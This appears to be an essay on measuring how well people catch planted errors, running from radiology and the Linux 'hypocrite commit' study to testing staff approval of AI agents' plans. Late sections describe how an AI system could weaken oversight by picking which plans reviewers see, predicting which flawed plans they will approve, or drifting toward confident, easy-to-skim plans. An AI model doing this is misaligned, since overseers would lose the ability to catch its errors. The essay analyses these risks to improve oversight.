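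People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in about three hours, knowing it was a study.

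| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 70% | 88% |
| Healthy scans flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their normal work. In the study session, all six readers found seven of those.

The usual explanation, that people who rarely see a target want more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), accounts for only part of the difference here. With the skill they showed in normal work (a d′ of about 1.4), radiologists who flagged 27% of the healthy scans would have caught about 77% of the cancers, but they caught 88%. Perhaps they also searched more carefully in the session. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of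 attention. But the radiologists' results cover only 50 cancers, too few to settle the matter, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to eliminate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at yet. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* finds the effect even for the hazards that drivers have most reason to look out for, so a tester can't assume that people will always notice a dangerous error.

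The tester has to keep planted errors about as rare as real ones. If 1 proposal in 200 is naturally bad, planting errors in 5 of every 100 makes bad proposals eleven times as common. But keeping planted errors rare makes the test slow. A reviewer who handles 100 proposals a month, one of them with a planted error, would need almost five years to see the 59 errors needed to show a miss rate below 5%. Evans and colleagues avoided this delay by scoring the whole practice as if it were one reader. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the inserted scans, so the study provides little evidence about any one radiologist.

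### When reviewers expect a test

The radiologists in the study session knew that no patients were waiting for results from the scans, which may also explain part of the 18-point gap. Evans and colleagues argue that real patients should, if anything, have motivated them more. That is plausible, but crime laboratories in the 1977 study did better on samples openly marked as tests, and Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched raised the share of targets they found. However, the referees in Godlee's trial who knew about the study did no better than those who didn't.

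The extra effort reviewers make when they know they are being tested probably fades, since nobody can keep it up for a year. A one-day test with an announced start therefore measures reviewers at their best. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell over a session, which is consistent with this, although tiredness would produce the same pattern.

Suspicion also raises the measured catch rate when a reviewer rejects planted proposals because she recognises them as fakes. If she recognises a fifth of them and catches 40% of the rest, her score will be 52%. The tester can leave out the ones she admits in the debriefing that she recognised.

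The better remedy is to tell reviewers that tests happen but not when, and to keep testing until they stop thinking about it. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted scan. They may still have been a little more careful than usual for the whole nine months, in which case their ordinary miss rate is above 30%. This hardly matters to an organisation that tests its reviewers permanently, because that level of care has become normal. It would matter if the organisation measured a good catch rate, cancelled the tests, and kept quoting the figure.

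### Errors nobody thought to plant

Planted errors can also make reviewers better at catching errors of the same kind. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a rare T or O among similar shapes. They mixed in extra screens that always contained a target, followed by feedback. When every extra target was a T, students found more Ts in the ordinary screens but no more Os, and the same held with the letters swapped. When a fifth of the extra targets were of one kind, the benefit for that kind was small.

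The participants were students looking at letters, so the result may not carry over fully to people reading documents. If it does, a court that plants wrong house numbers every month will train its judges to spot wrong house numbers. Its measured catch rate will rise, even though the judges will be no better at noticing that the evidence is three years old.

People can also overlook something obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known medical example, a 2013 experiment by Drew and colleagues, radiologists searched lung scans for signs of disease, and many never noticed a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews this experiment along with others that used medically significant findings, such as a large breast mass.

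Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, moved the test from images to text, which is closer to what people review in most approvals. They gave doctors four written radiology reports and hid either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who* in one of them. Missing the *Doctor Who* line shows that the doctor skipped a sentence, while missing the medical finding could harm a patient.

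A catch rate measured on errors that reviewers expect will usually overstate how well they catch unexpected ones. A tester can reduce the problem by changing the kinds of error often, asking different people to invent them, and always including one kind that the reviewers have never seen in a test. If reviewers catch 85% of the familiar kinds and 40% of the new one, the 85% reflects their familiarity with the test more than how well they review real work.

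Audits can show how much the tester's list leaves out. Suppose auditors re-read old approvals and find 40 real errors, 12 of them of kinds the tester never planted. A reviewer who catches 90% of the planted kinds would catch between 63% and 93% of errors like those 40, depending on how she does with the other 12. That range still doesn't account for errors that neither the tester nor the auditors thought of.

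### Proposers who want approval

A planted-error test can overstate a reviewer's catch rate when the proposer wants approval and knows which flaws she tends to miss. Suppose she catches 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of five kinds of flaw. A tester who plants all five equally often will measure a catch rate of 54%, but the proposer will use only the last kind, of which she catches 10%.

Two University of Minnesota researchers showed how such a proposer might work in a study of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can submit a change to the kernel, called a patch, and developers called maintainers review it. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe how they collected 138 old patches that had introduced bugs and analysed why reviewers had missed the bugs. They then used software to search the kernel for “immature vulnerabilities”,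 security holes with one condition still missing. They picked three, found a real minor bug to go with each, and wrote a patch of fewer than five lines for each pair. Each patch addressed the bug and supplied the missing condition.

This patch is much harder to catch than a random change. The bug was real, the patch was tiny, and part of the danger lay in code the patch didn't touch. Random edits would almost never produce such a patch.

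A dishonest proposer writes the whole proposal to fit the lie, so it lacks the inconsistencies that a tester's edit can introduce. The proposer can also leave out facts that the reviewer has no way of learning, as happened in the Carter Page surveillance applications.

An average catch rate can mislead because proposers may choose the kinds of flaw the reviewer tends to miss. The tester's best remedy is to pay someone for every flawed proposal he gets approved, and then report the catch rate for the kind of flaw the reviewer catches least often. In a small test, though, the lowest rate may be due to chance. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 70% for each of five kinds and the tester plants ten of each, there is a better than even chance that she will catch half or fewer of at least one kind. The tester should plant more errors of the kind with the lowest catch rate before drawing a conclusion.

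Even when a hired opponent plants the errors, the measured catch rate is probably too high. The hired opponent has less at stake than a real one, less time, and no way outside the test to learn what this reviewer overlooks.

### What went wrong with the Linux patches

Wu and Lu emailed their patches to the kernel's developers in August 2020 without telling them it was a test. They planned to wait until a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one. They report that maintainers agreed not to apply the patch in all three cases and that no flawed patch entered the kernel.

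The test caused an uproar anyway. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that the researchers had broken several documented rules, including by using false identities. They hadn't consulted the university's ethics board beforehand, and when the board later looked at the study, it decided that this was not research on human subjects. Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted the maintainers' time.

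In April 2021, members of the same research group sent five poor patches for a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for another test and banned the university from contributing. Kernel developers then re-examined 435 changes from the university that they had already accepted. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers who had helped. The April patches turned out to have been sent in good faith, and Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, asked on the mailing list whether the community owed the university an apology too. Testers seldom consider that, once caught, they can expect reviewers to reject their good proposals as well.

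The test was a weak measure of review. The advisory board took it as a sign that review works because developers had caught or ignored every incorrect patch, but a patch that everyone ignores stays out of the kernel whether it is good or bad. The researchers' procedure, by contrast, made the catch rate of the whole process look lower than it is. They planned to step in at the first favourable reply, so nobody could know whether another developer would have caught the error later. Three patches were also too few, since reviewers who miss 60% of such flaws would still catch all three about one time in 16.

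The cleanup, which happened only because of the scandal, was more informative. Of the university's 435 accepted changes, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and later changes had already fixed another 25. So about 15% of the accepted changes had contained errors, nearly all of them presumably honest mistakes that got through review.

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers explained that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout". The hospital study had already dealt with this problem by having radiologists consent in advance to a study that would insert cases without warning. The inserted scans carried fictitious names, and the system blocked them from official reports. A kernel project could have asked maintainers to agree to occasional tests at unannounced times over a year, with one senior developer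 able to stop any flawed patch.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require studies of developers to be opt-in, and say that developers have not consented to receiving deliberately flawed patches. They say such patches can drain developers' time and morale, damage trust, and put the software's users at risk.

Employers often run tests without asking each person. One LWN commenter said his workplace sends fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Another replied that a senior manager will have approved such tests and that employees accept the conditions when they take the job. Employees review most proposals, so a general notice and a responsible manager will usually be enough. Kernel maintainers answer to many organisations, or to none, so nobody could agree to a test on their behalf.

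Reviewers who volunteer for tests are probably more confident or more careful than those who refuse, so their catch rate will be too high for the whole group. If 60% agree and catch half of the planted errors, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because the other 40% might catch none of the errors or all of them. An employer can avoid this problem by making the tests a condition of the job for everybody.

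### Misses that may be sensible

A low catch rate can also make a good reviewer look bad. If radiologists screened 1,000 women, three of whom had cancer, the error rates in the mammogram study imply that reading the scans as they did in the study session would find about half a cancer more than their normal way of reading. It would also flag about 70 more healthy women, or roughly 130 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Evans and colleagues call it "usually wise" to be conservative about reporting very rare things, though they doubt that this holds for cancer screening, where a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm. A reviewer who approves travel expenses is probably right to be conservative.

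Experts also ignore things on purpose, or at least from habit. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked professional analysts and novices to compare fingerprints, one of which had a gorilla hidden in it. When the gorilla was large, the analysts were more likely than the novices to miss it. Robson and Tangen think this is most likely a sign of expertise, because the gorilla was largely irrelevant to the comparison and the analysts had learned to filter out what doesn't help them. Their interpretation is reasonable, since an analyst who stopped to examine every oddity would get through fewer prints.

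A planted-error test can underrate a reviewer if it counts trivial errors the same as serious ones. For example, a judge who is checking whether the evidence is recent may overlook a misspelt street name. If half of the planted errors are trivial, and she catches 90% of the serious ones and 14% of the trivial ones, her overall catch rate is 52%, and a manager who sees only that number may send her for training she doesn't need. Before the test, the tester should grade each error by the harm it would do, and then report the catch rate for each grade separately. If he grades the errors afterwards, he can too easily decide that whatever she missed was unimportant.

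Some trivial flaws are so conspicuous that missing them can be a sign of neglect, like the "rose gold iPhone" that a Utah officer gave as the place to search. To check whether a reviewer is neglectful or is sensibly ignoring trivial flaws, the tester can plant serious flaws that are just as easy to see. If she catches the serious flaws and lets the trivial ones through, she is focusing on what matters. If she misses both equally often, she probably isn't reading.

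## How could approval of AI plans be tested, and what would a good result show?

An organisation can test its staff's approvals by planting flaws in some of the plans they review. In an invented travel company, ten employees each review about 20 plans a week from the company's AI agent. One employee asks the agent to move the records of Belgian customers to a new database. The agent replies with a summary and eight steps, including copying the records, checking that none are missing, switching the website to the new database and keeping a backup of the old one.

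The tester takes plans like this one, after experts have confirmed that they are sound, and puts one flaw in each:

| Flaw | What the altered plan contains | What the employee has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned side effect | An import tool that emails every customer it adds, with no mention of the emails | The step and the tool's manual |
| Scope wider than requested | Records of all customers, not just Belgian ones | The plan and her own request |
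| Irreversible step described as reversible | Deletion of the old database "with a backup", after an earlier step has deleted the backup | Two steps of the plan |
| Cost left out of the summary | A €9,000 server rental in step 6 | The summary and the steps |

The employee can find the evidence for all four kinds of flaw, but each kind is in a different place, so a separate catch rate for each shows how far she looks. If she reads only the summary, she will miss the cost. If she reads every step but never opens a manual, she will catch the cost but miss the emails. Displaying the manual's warnings beside the step could fix the second problem, and would probably help more than a training course.

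The software swaps in an altered plan about one time in 20. If the employee rejects it, the software sends her the original as the agent's revised version. If she approves it, a colleague outside the test checks the original before the agent carries it out, because she has never seen it. The agent probably makes such mistakes less often than one time in 20, which will inflate the catch rate somewhat, but planting fewer flaws would make an already slow test take longer.

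### The verdict and the reason

A reviewer who rejects an altered plan without giving a reason may not have noticed the planted flaw. Suppose the travel company's employees reject 39% of plans as a matter of taste (the share that Claude Code's users reject for any reason), and independently notice 14% of the planted flaws. They will reject about 48% of the altered plans, and somebody who looked only at the verdicts would think they catch nearly half of the flaws.

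The test has to record why an employee rejected a plan. A grader who doesn't know which plans had a safeguard checks whether the stated reason names the planted flaw. Employees should also write a sentence when they approve a plan, because asking for reasons only when they reject one would discourage rejections. Some will edit a plan instead of rejecting it, as participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could by adding, rewriting or splitting steps. An edit should count as catching the flaw only if it removes it.

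The unaltered plans are used to measure the false-rejection rate. Experts re-read the rejected ones and sort the reasons for rejection into real flaws the experts had overlooked, matters of preference, and objections to something that was actually fine. Only the last group counts as false rejections.

### Testing a safeguard

The same procedure can test whether a safeguard helps. In a *pre-mortem*, the employee imagines that the plan has already failed and writes down why. An assigned *devil's advocate*, a colleague or another AI system, argues against the plan before she decides. In response to a *consider-the-opposite* prompt, she gives the best reason for the other verdict. The software randomly selects which plans come with the safeguard, and each group should include half of the altered plans.

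The number of altered plans needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates without and with the safeguard. The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement while limiting false alarms to 5%. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands, which is a plausible starting point for plans too. To detect a rise from 14% to 30%, the company needs about 100 altered plans per group, or 200 in total. Its employees see ten altered plans a week in total, so the test takes about 20 weeks.

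That calculation counts only rejections that name the flaw. If the company counted every rejection, those based on employees' taste would shrink the difference from 16 points to about 10 (48% against 57%), and the company would need about 400 altered plans per group.

Smaller improvements take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 14% to 20% would take about 600 altered plans per group, or more than two years. Testing all three safeguards at once against a control group would take about a year, after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive with three comparisons. Even a successful 20-week test would give only an imprecise estimate of the improvement. If employees caught 14 of 100 flaws without the safeguard and 30 of 100 with it, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 5 to 27 percentage points.

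The company should randomly assign the safeguard to plans rather than to people. Suppose five employees used it for every plan and the other five never did. If differences between employees account for a tenth of the variation in catches, each group of five can never supply more information than 50 independent reviews, however long the test runs. Having all ten employees use the safeguard on a random selection of their plans avoids this limit. But an employee who does a pre-mortem on one plan may think the same way about the next plan without being asked to, which would make the safeguard look less effective than it is.

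The plans without the safeguard should come with a dull task of similar length, such as summarising the plan in one sentence. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether an effect came from the question or from making people pause.

### More cautious or more discerning?

A safeguard can raise the catch rate just by making people refuse more often. The table shows three ways the catch rate could rise from 14% to 30% if 10 in 1,000 plans are bad.

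| | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Counterfactual sensitivity | Skill (d′) | Extra bad plans stopped, per 1,000 | Extra good plans refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14% | 3% | 0.11 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Both rates rise equally | 30% | 19% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 158 |
| Same skill, readier to refuse | 30% | 9% | 0.21 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 59 |
| More skill | 30% | 3% | 0.27 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

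If the refusal rates for good and bad plans both rise by 16 percentage points, the safeguard has made the employees more cautious but no better at telling good plans from bad ones. They would get nearly the same result by randomly refusing almost a fifth of the plans they would otherwise have approved. For each extra bad plan they stop, they also refuse about 100 more good ones.

Counterfactual sensitivity rises in both of the last two rows, but skill rises only in the last. Getting people to refuse more readily may be worthwhile even if their skill doesn't improve, but the company could do that by telling them to, without spending time on pre-mortems.

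The false-rejection rate is easy to measure. Over 20 weeks the employees see about 3,800 unaltered plans, so if they wrongly reject around 10% of them, the test can estimate the difference between the two groups' rates to within about two percentage points.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Researchers who study advice from AI systems usually report *over-reliance*, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and *under-reliance*, the share of correct advice that they refuse. Over-reliance is 100% minus the catch rate, and under-reliance is the false-rejection rate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance requires both to be low, and that past research has often examined them separately.

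*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the travel company's test. Its 214 participants each reviewed an AI system's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts it had written from those plans. Two plans were sound, and the other three each had one planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant extra steps. The researchers compared participants' written feedback with the known flaws, so an approval or a vague complaint didn't count as catching a flaw.

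Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to pick a step in the AI system's plan and state the assumptions behind it. Others had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed, which is close to a pre-mortem. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the what-if question accepted flawed plans most often, and those who looked for assumptions did so least often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that either question works better than a simple click. It gives a reason to doubt that a pre-mortem will help, but the what-if question asked about a critical step, which directs attention to the steps in the plan rather than to missing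 ones. A true pre-mortem, which starts from the failure of the whole plan, might help people find more omissions.

The statistical model that Ghosh and colleagues used to adjust for differences between participants makes the result harder to interpret. In the model, the people who looked for assumptions had the lowest accuracy, and their odds of a correct answer were less than half those of the "Proceed" group. Ghosh and colleagues describe this ordering as consistent with the raw results, but it is the reverse of them. Accuracy on the flawed plans is also higher in the model, while the raw accuracy was lower on them. Both reversals would make sense if the model had accidentally counted wrong answers as right ones, and in that case looking for assumptions would have helped significantly. This is a guess that would need to be checked against the data.

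Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although the people who answered it accepted flawed plans most often. A company that chose its safeguard based on employees' preferences would probably have picked it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, where people found the interventions that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome.

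An AI system that plays devil's advocate seems to make people more cautious. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), it reduced over-reliance whether the underlying AI was accurate or not, but it also increased under-reliance. This matches the table's middle rows, though we would need the sizes of both changes to tell which row fits better. The experiment also suggests that the drawback is larger when the underlying AI is usually right, because challenging it then mostly produces false rejections.

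Adapting the AI's arguments to each user's level of trust might avoid the trade-off. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that argued for its answer when a user's trust was low and against it when trust was high. Users with low trust refused 44% of correct advice, down from 65%, and users with high trust accepted 42% of wrong advice, down from 56%. Because these figures come from different groups of users, they don't show whether the arguments against the AI's answer also made trusting users refuse more correct advice. Each condition had only 30 participants. An approval system that used this method would also need to measure trust before every decision.

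Some safeguards have no detectable effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received written analyses by a language model while they used an AI system to predict incomes or reoffending. The analyses had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one after another. None of these experiments tested employees over months of ordinary work, where flaws are rarer and people have had time to get bored.

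### Proposals for testing approval of agents

The most developed proposal for testing whether staff really review an AI agent's plans comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, suggests that banks write a profile for every agent, stating how much it does on its own and what limits it. The draft defines five tiers of autonomy. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

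If the logs show that staff accept an agent's proposals by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as T3 rather than T2, even if the software asks for approval. This seems the right consequence for a failed test, because it makes the bank prove that its other controls are good enough and doesn't put the blame on a tired employee.

Hsu and colleagues suggest using approval times, rates of editing and rejection, and *habituation testing* as evidence. In a habituation test, the bank periodically inserts proposals that are harmless but materially incorrect, blocks them before they take effect and measures how many the reviewers catch. The catch rate should be the main evidence. The draft sets no pass mark. It cites a May 2026 discussion paper on autonomy tiers by a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. The group supplies the paper only on request, which makes the idea hard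 for outsiders to examine.

Hsu and colleagues say that these measures need calibration, protection for workers and safeguards against punitive use. They leave open whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. A bank could begin to find out by comparing employees' catch rates in the test with their record on real errors discovered later.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar test and call the planted errors "canaries". A missed canary could prompt a break, a move to other work or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews. They also mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people have a reason to score well on it. A single miss is weak evidence about a reviewer. Someone who catches 90% of planted errors will miss at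 least one of the next ten about 65% of the time, so a rule that requires retraining after one miss would mostly apply to people who were just unlucky.

Some proposals rely on ordinary records instead. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% came to approve more. An analysis of the reviewers' comments suggested that this was due to habituation rather than better code. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, having someone re-check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside the defects found later. The defect counts are the most useful of these, though they miss defects that are never found.

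### What a pass cannot show

Suppose the travel company's employees catch 80 of 100 altered plans, name the flaw each time and wrongly reject 3% of sound plans. That would be a very good result, because it would show that their approvals depend strongly on whether a plan has flaws like these.

A good result wouldn't show that employees would notice a consequence nobody at the company could foresee, since no tester can plant one. If a new database shared data with a partner firm through a setting nobody knew about, no plan altered for the test would have prepared the employees for it.

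Simulators can help a little. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors that watch an agent work in a simulated office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, but it can intervene only once per run. Stopping an agent that would have succeeded counts against the supervisor, and so does letting it make a mistake. A tester could give people the same job. Because a simulator can rerun the same situation with a different decision, the tester can discover bad plans that he didn't design, but he will still miss any consequence that the simulator leaves out.

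A pass also can't show that employees would catch flawed plans from a system that chooses which plans they see. Suppose an employee would reject 80% of flawed plans of a certain kind. If the system drafts ten such plans and can predict perfectly which ones she would approve, there is an 89% chance that it will have at least one she would approve. No real system predicts that well, but even modestly accurate predictions would bring her catch rate below 80%.

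An AI system can come to produce plans that discourage close review without any intent to deceive. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which developers train a system on its users' approvals. A tired user approves plans that are confident and easy to skim, so the training favours plans like that, and the user then has even less reason to look closely. Planted errors may not reveal this change because the tester, not the system, wrote them. Planting flaws in the system's newest plans while keeping their style could make the test more realistic.

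A system can also decide which questions reach a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which a coordinating program receives an agent's requests for human input and decides which to pass on. If it passes on only half of the bad plans, an employee who catches 80% of those stops 40% of all bad plans. The company can find this out only by having someone review a random sample of the plans that no employee saw.

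### Which approvals should people still give?

One argument for replacing human approval of routine actions with automated checks is that, in Anthropic's test, an AI classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking users to confirm actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

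Automated checks are also much easier to test. Showing that a checker misses fewer than 1% of flaws requires 299 altered plans. Testing one employee on that many would take years, but software can go through them in an afternoon, and again after every update.

Simple rules could catch some of the planted flaws. A program can compare the number of records in a plan with the number in the request, add up the costs and block any deletion without a working backup. Unmentioned side effects are harder to catch. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether automated monitors can find consequential choices an agent never told its user about and point to the evidence.

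Most proposals reserve human approval for a few actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk steps, while high-impact actions such as moving money generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin, which reduces the harm from a bad approval without requiring people to be more attentive.

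People may not review high-stakes plans more carefully when software handles the routine ones. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw fewer prompts did not review them more carefully. A company should therefore check whether automating routine approvals helps its employees catch more flaws in high-stakes plans. It could automate those approvals for a random half of its teams and plant the same flaws in the high-stakes plans of both halves.

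Hsu and colleagues go further and argue that an agent working without approval, inside tested limits, may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose *justified delegation*, under which an agent's range of actions should grow only where evidence supports, among other things, limited authority, detection of failures and safe recovery. By that standard, a poor catch rate isn't enough to justify removing human approval, because the company also needs evidence that whatever replaces it works.

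One reason to keep human approval, apart from catching errors, is that some actions need a person's authority. A bank's customer has to authorise a payment from her account even if the software that prepared it never makes a mistake, because it is her money. Her approval is meaningful if she knew what she was agreeing to and could have refused. Planting errors in the payment details can test whether she noticed the amount and the recipient, but not whether the payment was a good idea.

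Accountability is a weaker reason to have a person approve every action. If an employee signs 500 plans a day, the company can blame her for a bad one, but she has no real chance to prevent the harm. Hsu and colleagues propose that a named owner answer for the agent as a whole. That person could choose its limits, read the test results and shut the agent down, which is more realistic than reading everything it does.

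Plans also involve matters of preference, which software can't settle by checking facts. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers use planning with an agent to work out what the task requires, so the plan helps them decide what they want as well as check what the agent plans to do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed along the way. A tester can't plant an error against a standard the reviewer hasn't settled, but can plant one that contradicts something she has already said, as the travel company does when it widens the scope of her request.

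In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. When users spot a mistake earlier, the agent has less work to redo. This supports approvals that users want, but it doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous plan.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are better aligned with what people want. They argue that no system will suit everybody because users can want conflicting things, and that training on people's ratings works only if the ratings are sound. The people a plan affects may want something different from what users want. Zhu and Cai note that these people may not have delegated anything to the agent or helped operate it, and say they need their own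 ways to be notified, object and get a remedy. When the travel company's employee approves a plan to move customer records, she can speak for the company but not for the customers.
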